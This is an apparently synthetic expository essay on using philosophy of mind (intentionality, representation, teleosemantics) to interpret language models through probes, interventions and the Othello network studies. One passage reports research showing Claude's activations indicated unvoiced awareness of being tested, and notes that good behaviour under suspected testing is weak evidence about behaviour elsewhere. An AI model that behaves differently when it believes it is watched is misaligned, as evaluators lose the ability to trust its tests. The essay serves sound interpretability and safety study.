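# Using philosophy of mind to interpret and steer AI systems

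## Working out what a system thinks from how it is built

Philosophy of mind studies what beliefs, desires, sensations and other mental states are, and how they relate to brains and bodies. Some philosophers and AI researchers want to apply its theories to artificial systems. They hope to learn what a system believes and what it is aiming at by studying how it is built and how it works, and then to use that knowledge to decide how to change the system or how far to trust it. Most of their examples come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

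### Weights, activations and how researchers read them

A language model is an artificial neural network made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results, puts the sum through a fixed function and passes the outcome on. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, across millions or billions of examples, so that the network gets better at some task. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To produce text, the program adds a likely token to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. After this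 basic training, developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, which turns it from a text-completer into an assistant.

The objective a language model was trained on doesn't fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner call confusing the two the redescription fallacy. An example is arguing that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. By the same reasoning, animals could do nothing but reproduce, because natural selection shaped them for reproduction. Training rewards good predictions, but people have to look inside a network to learn what it came to do internally to make them.

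When a language model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer revises those lists based on the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" can reflect the link with "class". The model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations are different for every input. A list of a thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, which is why researchers talk about "activation space" and directions in it. Researchers can copy out every one of these numbers, which no neuroscientist can do for a living brain, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

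A probe is one way to supply labels. To test whether a model tracks if a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, labels each set "singular" or "plural", and trains a small separate classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on sentences not used in its training, the activations carry the information. The same method works for more ambitious properties, such as truth. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a truth probe that receives activations instead of the sentences themselves. The activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" come with the label "true", and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false".

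A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, just as a thermometer on the wall carries information about a room's temperature even if the heating isn't connected to it. So researchers also intervene by changing the activations and observing the effects downstream. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number damaged a model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Steering is the same operation used to push behaviour in a chosen direction.

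### Aboutness, attitudes and folk psychology

The probe is meant to detect what philosophers call intentionality, or aboutness, which is the power of one thing to stand for another. A picture of a dog is about a dog, and the belief that the shop is shut is about the shop. The word misleads people because it has no special connection with intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is one of many states that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and fears. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. If Brentano was right, anyone who found a state of a network that was really about something would have found a mind. But many later philosophers have tried to explain aboutness by ordinary causal patterns in nature, and the Routledge Encyclopedia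 of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* points out that on this approach, things without minds might have it too.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses in that role. AI researchers often apply the word more loosely, to any pattern of activation, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). In the stricter sense, every representation has a vehicle, which does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the terrain. In a network, the vehicle might be a single unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be dogs, or the language of the input. The usual term in AI, "feature", can mean either. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes two influential interpretability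 papers in which "features" are sometimes parts of the network and sometimes properties of the things shown in images. This ambiguity hides the difference between two research questions: whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and which part of the network does the representing.

Some contents are propositions rather than single things or properties. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as *it will rain today*. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of belief gives the pattern for sentences that report one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Somebody else might fear or simply believe the same thing, and would act differently as a result.

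People constantly explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice called folk psychology. A man who sees his neighbour running down the road thinks that she wants to catch the bus and believes it is about to leave. He doesn't need to know anything about brains to do this. Philosophers disagree about how much folk psychology commits us to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) contrasts a heavy-duty reading, on which beliefs and desires are real inner causes of what people do, with light-duty readings. The best-known light-duty reading is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats talk of beliefs as a quick way of predicting a complicated system and makes few assumptions about what is inside.

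### Varieties of interpretability

Interpretability is the practice of explaining in human terms what an AI system is doing. It covers many different kinds of work, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) divides in stages in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He first sets aside explainability, which is explanation for the people a system affects, such as telling a patient why the software suspects a certain disease. Interpretability in his narrower sense is explanation for theorists.

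Interpretability may be behavioural, working only from a system's inputs and outputs, or mechanistic, working from its internals. Mechanistic work may in turn be algorithmic or representational. Algorithmic interpretability aims to recover the procedure that a network carries out, often by isolating a "circuit", a subset of the network that does one job. Representational interpretability aims to identify what the internal states stand for. Chalmers's paper focuses on a further division of representational interpretability into conceptual and propositional. Conceptual interpretability identifies the concepts a system uses, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, while propositional interpretability identifies its attitudes to whole propositions, such as a belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large.

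Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell what it thinks. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Even the full proposition would leave out the most important thing, which is whether the system holds it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers would like a running record of such attitudes, which he calls thought logging, but existing methods are a long way from providing one. By his assessment, the best tool for finding unanticipated items is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. He says it mostly finds concepts, while probes can detect some propositions but reveal little about goals.

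The categories in this scheme overlap. Chalmers mentions work that studies what systems represent without looking inside them, so some representational work is also behavioural. Williams and colleagues go further and call a sharp split between mechanism and behaviour misleading at best. They argue that careful study of behaviour reveals the phenomena that need a mechanistic explanation, and that the way a model breaks down in unusual cases helps narrow down what the mechanism could be.

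### The argument for using philosophy

With this vocabulary the proposal comes down to a short argument. Its parts come from several authors.

1. Making an AI system safe requires knowing what it takes to be so and what it aims at.
2. What it takes to be so and what it aims at depend on its computation, its history and its surroundings.
3. Philosophy has partial theories of how they depend on those things.
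4. So those theories should guide how people read and steer AI systems.

Chalmers supports the claim about safety by contrasting a system that believes a war has started with one that has a war as its goal. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so telling a system's lies from its mistakes also requires some idea of what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists deception, intention and agency among the notions that depend on belief.

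Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations into ordinary English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Anthropic's researchers applied this method to their own model, Claude, during tests. On a standard set of coding problems, the descriptions indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of the problems. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never voiced the suspicion. In real conversations, from users who had agreed to share them, it was below 1%. If a model behaves well partly because it believes it is being tested, its good behaviour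 is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions sometimes invent details, including phrases that do not occur in the text, and that inventions about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Even more accurate descriptions would not settle whether a given activation is a *suspicion of being tested* or only reflects the text's resemblance to test material. That depends on what a belief is. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether anything in a language model fits the concepts of belief, desire, goal and intention. If nothing does, safety researchers will have to look for something else to know about the model.

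Premise 2 concerns where the facts about a system's attitudes come from. Chalmers calls the task of working out those attitudes computational interpretation. It means solving for a network's propositional attitudes given its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with the relevant facts about its environment. He models it on radical interpretation, a project from the 1970s that posed the same problem about a human being. The environment is included because internals may not be enough. A strip of metal in a thermostat bends in the same way in a kitchen and in a greenhouse, and which room's temperature it registers depends on where it hangs. One challenge to the premise is therefore externalism, the view that content depends partly on surroundings or history. Another is that all the facts together might still fit several interpretations equally well. Friedman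 and Duede add a practical doubt, arguing that however good researchers' access to a model's internals, they can settle what it believes or wants only by carefully studying its behaviour in many settings. Asking the system might avoid this work, so the reliability of introspection and self-report is relevant here too.

The partial theories in premise 3 mostly build on two ideas, information and use. On the first, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, as certain neurons in the visual system respond to edges. On the second, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Chalmers observes that AI laboratories already use both ideas. Researchers test for information with probes and for use with interventions. This is decent evidence that the theories are relevant, though it doesn't show how much the laboratories needed philosophers to point this out. The theories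 are also unfinished. Those based on information work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while those based on use handle abstractions better but often fail to determine a single content for a state. For belief in particular, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that no theory has won general acceptance. Misrepresentation is a test for this premise, because a theory of what a state represents has to explain how the state can be wrong.

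The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. A theory can be true but too coarse to help anyone choose between two experiments, so the argument also needs the premise that the theories improve on what engineers would have done without them. Williams and colleagues think they do, and want philosophy to be an ongoing part of interpretability research. The way to check is to look at the results of steering and at what philosophical ideas have changed in practice. AI may also help philosophy. Chalmers expects it to be a testbed for theories of content, and perhaps a source of better ones.

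### Four positions on AI attitudes

Behind the argument is a dispute about whether AI systems have beliefs and desires at all. There are four main positions.

- Realists hold that a system really has beliefs and desires if its internal states do the job that beliefs and desires do in people, whatever the system is made of.
- Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them, so that no particular internal state is necessary.
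- Deflationists speak only of states with a belief-like or goal-like role, in the sense in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, and make no claim that the system has a mind.
- Eliminativists regard belief and desire as parts of a crude everyday theory that science should replace, and see no reason to carry them over to machines.

The realist position usually relies on functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes from this that an AI with internal states functionally identical to human beliefs has beliefs. Whether any current model meets that condition is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein approach it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by examining models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

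Interpretivists and deflationists differ less than they appear to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In a passage that Congdon quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines a quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define a belief. Chalmers is defining a new term, while interpretivists claim that the definition describes what belief actually is.

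The deflationary reading is enough for this argument. Someone who wants to know whether a system has war as its goal needs to know what the relevant state does, and can ask later whether the system has a mind. Eliminativists are harder to accommodate because they object to the categories of "belief" and "desire". Chalmers concedes that these may be poor categories for AI, but replies that any useful explanation of these systems will still need something close to goals and models of the world.

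## When an internal state stands for something

A network can have war as a goal only if something inside it stands for war. Philosophers have tried for about fifty years to explain what makes an internal state stand for something, mostly by thinking about brains. Three of their ideas have become tests that researchers can run on a network: whether a state carries information about a thing, whether the system uses that information, and whether relations among the system's states match relations among the things.

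### Information, use and structure

Smoke carries information about fire, and a tree's rings carry information about its age. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on this relation in 1981. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Later theorists required only that the state make it more probable.

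The usual measure of the looser relation is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. With Z for some property of the input, h for the network's activations, and H for uncertainty in bits, the definition is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Suppose half the sentences in a test have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Before anyone looks at the activations, the uncertainty about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural is one bit. If the activations always determine the answer, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If they only ever make one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

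Information is common, though. A tree's rings carry information about its age, even though nothing in the tree counts them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can have high mutual information with its surroundings without having any state that represents them, and that Dretske himself distinguished information from representation.

Use theories are meant to supply what is missing by considering what the rest of the system does with a state. Ruth Millikan gives the main role to the "consumer" of a representation, the part of the system that acts on it. Jerry Fodor required that representations have causal power over behaviour. The matching experiment is to intervene on the state and check whether behaviour changes as its supposed content predicts.

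Structural theories use maps as their model of representation. Robert Cummins, and later Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, argued that a set of states represents a set of things by sharing its structure. This means the states can be paired with the things so that when two states stand in a certain relation, the things paired with them stand in a corresponding one. On a road map, for example, dots that are closer together stand for towns that are closer together. But shared structure is easy to find, because with a free choice of relations, almost any two collections of the same size can be made to correspond. Nicholas Shea therefore counts a correspondence only when the system exploits it in doing its job.

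A state can pass one test and fail another. The sensor in a smoke alarm carries information that the alarm uses, but it is a single on-off switch, so it has no internal relations that could mirror anything. An atlas that nobody opens mirrors the world's coastlines but doesn't guide anyone.

### Harding's experimental conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned criteria of this kind into conditions that experiments can test. Her criteria are information, use, and a further condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, which has its own problems. She leaves out structural correspondence. She offers the criteria as elements that many theories share, not as a complete definition.

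Her set-up splits a network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into a list of activations, h, and the downstream part turns h into an output. The researcher chooses a task, a way of scoring outputs on it, and a property Z that the activations might represent, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular.

A probe can show that an internal state meets the information criterion. Its loss measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the right answers, and on average this can't fall below H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations h are known. So a low loss on new inputs guarantees that the mutual information is high. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, also describes training a probe as a way of estimating mutual information. A high loss doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple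 to find it.

Use is harder to test. The claim is that the network would do worse if the activations carried less information about Z but were otherwise the same. But nobody knows how the downstream part of the network extracts information about Z from the activations, so it is unclear exactly what to remove. Harding therefore treats successful probes as stand-ins for the ways it might do so. Researchers can narrow the set of stand-ins, for instance by allowing only linear probes (which take weighted sums of the activations) or only the smallest probes that work. An intervention *a*, which changes h into a(h), then has to meet two conditions.

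- The ablate condition is that H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful stand-in probe g for Z. In words, the change leaves all of those probes less certain about Z.
- The control condition is that D(g(h) ‖ g(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every successful stand-in probe g for any other property. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, so the change must leave the answers about everything else nearly as they were.

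The network uses the information if an intervention that meets both conditions makes its output worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes the probabilities to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may have suffered, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention disrupted something else.

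Researchers can also change an internal state so that it represents something different. Harding's modify condition requires D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)), where q is the answer they want the probes to give. The change must bring every stand-in probe's output closer to q, and the control condition must still hold.

The control condition matters because one set of activations can carry several contents at once. Harding imagines a language model choosing between "waves" and "wave" after "the man with the children." An experimenter removes what seems to be the information about number, and the model starts to treat the two verbs as equally likely. But without the experimenter noticing, the change also scrambled information about which words depend on which. The model may have needed that information, and the experimenter may have wrongly attributed the effect to the loss of information about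 number.

This is her complaint about iterative null-space projection, a popular erasure method. The method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the part of the activations that the probe reads, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards. A more serious problem, which affects the control condition, is that deleting one property damages another if their probes read overlapping parts of the activations, and some overlap is unavoidable once there are more properties than dimensions. A drop in performance is then no reason to prefer the hypothesised content to the one confounded with it. The method also makes the probes as uncertain as possible, when the test requires only some increase in uncertainty.

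Harding still thinks it gives coarse evidence. For finer evidence, she proposes adjusting the activations step by step, with a penalty for any change in the outputs of probes for other properties. No experiment can check every property or every possible probe, so she treats her conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees. Where two properties can't be separated, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

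To avoid the question of whether a model's states refer to anything outside its text, Harding lets the researcher choose the task. Her examples are mostly grammatical. Passing her tests therefore shows only that a state represents a property of the input for the purposes of that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition and a closely related condition on use, but leaves out misrepresentation.

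### The Othello network

The best-studied example is a small network that learned to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. Every move must flip at least one disc, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours on the board, which keep changing.

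In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as F5 and D6, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. It was not given the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

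Their results on representation are old now, but they set the pattern for later work. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, and let the network continue from there. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each move wrongly included or left out as an error. The average was 2.68 errors per case without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

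A nonlinear probe can do some computing itself, so it may have worked out the board from a record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry in its overview of the experiments. The interventions partly answer it, since the network's own predictions followed the edited board. They also gave a rough check on the control condition, because scrambling other squares would often have produced wrong moves.

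Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. A linear probe has little capacity to compute an Othello position, so this is much stronger evidence that the network computes it.

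Some of a probe's accuracy could come from the list of moves alone, so Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked the network by comparing each probe with a "floor", the accuracy that a simple description of the input already allows. For Othello, the description records who placed each disc but leaves out the flips. This description gives 80% accuracy on black, white and empty, so a linear probe that scores 74% on those labels is not evidence that the network tracks anything beyond disc placement. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99%, over a floor of 81%, and recovers 92% of the available improvement, so the network does track the flips, in the form that Nanda and colleagues found.

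The evidence for structural correspondence is more recent and less complete. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights and saw something like a grid, but a jumbled grid also appeared for untrained networks. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe with one list of numbers for each square, another for each state a square can be in, and a table that joins them. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square lists were true neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were. That figure was 24% for the same kind of probe trained on real boards written in a random code, with no network involved, and 3% for one trained on boards with random colours.

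The lists mirror the board more closely than one would expect from the statistics of the game, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network uses this structure. Edits made with their probe changed the network's moves correctly, which shows that it uses the contents of squares. Shea's version of the test would require it to use the *nearness* of one square's list to another's, and the edits don't show that. On present evidence, the network passes the information test and the use test, but it may not use the structural correspondence.

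A system can use a representation that doesn't fully explain what the system does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing a two-step process, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways to reach an answer, including shortcuts for a nearly full board.

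### What "feature" names

The Othello network also shows why the word "feature" causes confusion. Researchers first reported that the network encoded the board nonlinearly, then that it encoded it linearly. Both reports were correct because they concerned different contents. The first concerned the colour of each disc, and the second concerned whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Saying that "the feature is nonlinear" therefore mixes a claim about the vehicle (how the activations are arranged) with a choice of content (which property to look for).

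Nanda and colleagues give a neater example, a hypothetical network that computes gravitational force and contains a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The unit could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and its activations are the same either way. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher has to look at how later layers use the value. If they use it directly in Newton's law, distance squared is the more natural answer.

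It is also unclear what counts as the vehicle. Harding points out that a single list of activations carries no information on its own, though people speak as if it did, just as a single flag carries none without a code. So the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, warns against expecting one kind of vehicle or one format throughout a network. Natural languages, for example, have both words and sentences, which represent in different ways.

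A complete list of directions in a model's activation space would not be enough to check each of its features for danger. The list would identify the vehicles, which are the internal states that represent things. Someone would still have to work out their contents, or what each direction stands for, possibly in combination with others. Two directions might turn out to have the same content.

### Whether language models qualify

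Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. Besides information, causal power and structure, they consider whether a system's representations take part in recognisable reasoning, and whether something like natural selection produced them. They think training is such a process because it keeps the settings that reduce error. Adjustments in training aren't random, as natural mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter to a representation's content.

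Their evidence for information is the Othello network and probes of Meta's language model Llama-2 that recover the latitude and longitude of places named in its input. They add experiments that traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence for causal power. When that model wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line leading up to the word. The same features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and only the last step used machinery specific to each language.

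Goldstein and Levinstein's structural evidence includes an experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Given a few examples that matched names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes, it could then match blues. It could also apply directions such as north and east to grids that the experimenters had rotated. These results are behavioural, so one has to infer the relations among internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study that directly compared models' internal lists of numbers for colour words with human judgements of similarity and found a partial match.

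Some of this evidence has weakened. Garg found that short runs of letters in a place's name explain 61% of the variation in coordinates across the world. The Llama-2 probes explain considerably more, so the evidence for a world map still holds. For places in New York City, the letters explain 33%, while the published probes explain 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the largest. Those probes may be detecting little more than borough names and street numbers.

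A more general weakness is that the evidence comes from different systems. The best evidence of information and use comes from the Othello network, much of the evidence of structure comes from GPT-3, and the rhyme example comes from Claude. Together they make it plausible that networks of this type can meet every condition, but they don't show that any single state of a language model meets them all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows what a unified test would look like, using a small network that judges whether pairs of items match. The same internal state in that network carries the information about a match and feeds it into the answer. Nobody has done the equivalent for a concept such as *war* in a large model.

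Other objections concern what the tests leave out. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever having seen an island. They argue that the octopus can't understand an islander's description of a new catapult, and that a system trained only on text can't understand language either. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause text about cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the model. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, for example, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein remain undecided about the octopus, since nobody has said whether it has internal states with the right structure and effects.

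Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. When tested, some of the maps that models build of cities turned out to be incoherent, and models that have learned that A is B sometimes miss that B is A. They suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are extremely complicated and sensitive to context. That may be right, but it makes their thesis harder to refute, and a representation that appears or disappears depending on how a question is worded is less useful to a safety researcher. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of their conditions to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them more fully.

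That concession seems correct, and it makes the claim about representation less consequential. The case that language models represent *some* things is strong, because information and use are modest requirements and experiments have repeatedly shown that models meet them. This establishes much less about minds than the title *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* might suggest. Whether models also have the dispositions to act that desires require is a separate question.

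### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as AI models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text, and they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would have to recover the reality that produces them.

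The evidence is a structural correspondence between models. Researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. If the hypothesis were true, it would help with interpretation, because a dictionary worked out for one model might carry over to another.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. This shows that the original result was not peculiar to one network. It gives only limited support for convergence on reality, since all seven models learned the same game from the same kind of record.

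Models can agree because of patterns in their data rather than because of the world they share. Lee and colleagues' random code used no network but still produced some of the board's geometry, because real Othello positions have regular patterns. Vision and language models learn from pictures and captions that people chose to make and post, so they could agree because they absorbed the same human habits of selection and description.

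Similar structure also doesn't guarantee the same content. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several networks of properties can share one structure, which leaves open which of them a set of states refers to. Two models could match each other perfectly and both fit several subject matters equally well. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* distinguishes statistical encoding from representation, so similar encodings in two models are not necessarily similar representations, since one model might use a pattern that the other contains but doesn't use.

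The Othello network also gives reason to question the word "reality". It represents the discs as "mine" and "yours", rather than black and white as a neutral spectator would, because ownership matters for choosing the next legal move. If a network's task shapes its categories in this way, models should converge to the extent that they share tasks as well as a world. Most large models today are trained similarly, so their growing similarity is weak evidence about what a system with quite different aims would represent.

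## How an internal state can be wrong

Harding's conditions for representation included the possibility of misrepresentation. A state can carry information and be used by the network without meeting that condition. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in a dark field has a thought that is about horses and false of the animal they see. Asking whether a model is mistaken, or whether it is telling people something it takes to be false, assumes that a state's content can differ from the facts. These questions make no sense unless a network's states can be wrong in a way similar to the thought about the horse.

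### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper is now one of the causes of that person's "cat" state, so the theory implies that the state represents *cats or crumpled paper* and was correct. The same reasoning applies to any apparent mistake, so the theory can't account for error. Philosophers follow Jerry Fodor in calling this the disjunction problem, because of the "or".

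Using correlations instead of causes doesn't help, as an invented example shows. A network processes 1,000 images, of which 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show neither. One of its states fires on 95 of the horse images, 18 of the night cow images and no others.

| Reading of the state | Wrong firings | Missed cases | Total errors | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 18 | 5 | 23 | 0.35 bits |
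| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.47 bits |

A researcher who wants the best correlation will choose *horse or cow at night*, whether they count errors or measure information. The 18 firings at cows then count as correct. The researcher can also remove the last seven errors by choosing *any horse or night cow except these seven*, which fits perfectly. If the best-fitting description always determines what the state represents, then the state represents whatever makes it fire and is never wrong.

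Intervening on the state may not settle what it represents. If switching it on makes the network print "horse", someone still has to work out whether that output stands for only horses or also for cows seen at night.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss stop-sign detectors that fail when someone adds a few bits of coloured tape to a sign, or a layer of pixels too faint for people to notice. Engineers usually call this "misclassification". Cappelen and Dever point out that the word is correct only if the system really was a stop-sign detector. It may instead have been tracking a complicated visual pattern shared by most of the stop signs in its training photographs. In that case its output was accurate, because the altered sign lacks the pattern.

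### Error as malfunction

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to explain content, and therefore error. The explanation has four steps.

1. A thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind are there. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so hearts spread. The noise was a by-product.
2. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped.
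3. Some internal states have the function of occurring under a certain condition, because earlier states of the same kind helped their owners by doing so.
4. That condition is the state's content. If the state occurs when the condition doesn't hold, it misrepresents, much as a stopped heart malfunctions.

Supporters of the view disagree about how to find the condition in step 3. Their standard example is a frog that darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly in the frog's pond.

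Dretske later held that a state represents what selection or learning recruited it to indicate. He worried about ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's solution at the time was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signals could be what the state represents instead.

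Millikan looks instead at the state's consumer and asks what had to be true on past occasions when acting on the state succeeded. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there, so the state means *frog food*. Karen Neander objects that a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so they couldn't have been selected for responding to it. In her view, the state means something like *small, dark, moving thing*. So when a frog snaps at a drifting bit of dirt, its state is wrong on Millikan's account but correct on Neander's. Neander's account still allows for error, because a frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand.

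This disagreement affects predictions. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a state that responds to red. They enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means *fewer predators this way*. But if someone puts a red flag among the predators, the kimu will walk eagerly towards it. Neander's reading is better for predicting what a system will do in new surroundings, while Millikan's explains why the state exists.

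### Training in place of natural selection

Goldstein and Levinstein extend these steps to artificial networks by comparing training with natural selection. The function of a weight setting is whatever it did to reduce the loss, the measure of the network's errors.

Suppose the 1,000 images came from the network's training data, and people had labelled them all correctly. Firing at horses lowered the loss, but firing at cows at night raised it by pushing the network towards the answer "horse" when the label was "not a horse". Training kept the state because it fired at horses, despite the errors on cows, so its content is *horse* and all 23 errors are real. This reading is correct even though it fits the state's firing less well than the other reading, and a researcher could not have learned that from correlations in the finished network.

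Now suppose the labellers had mistaken all 20 night cows for horses. Training only compares the network's answers with the labels, and measured against these labels, the state makes only 7 errors. Firing at night cows now lowered the loss, so the content is *horse or cow at night*, or perhaps *what the labellers would call a horse*. The state is therefore correct when it fires at a night cow, even though the labellers were wrong to call the animal a horse. Training can thus fail to give a state the content its makers had in mind, and a network that learns from human judgements may come to represent the judgements instead of the facts.

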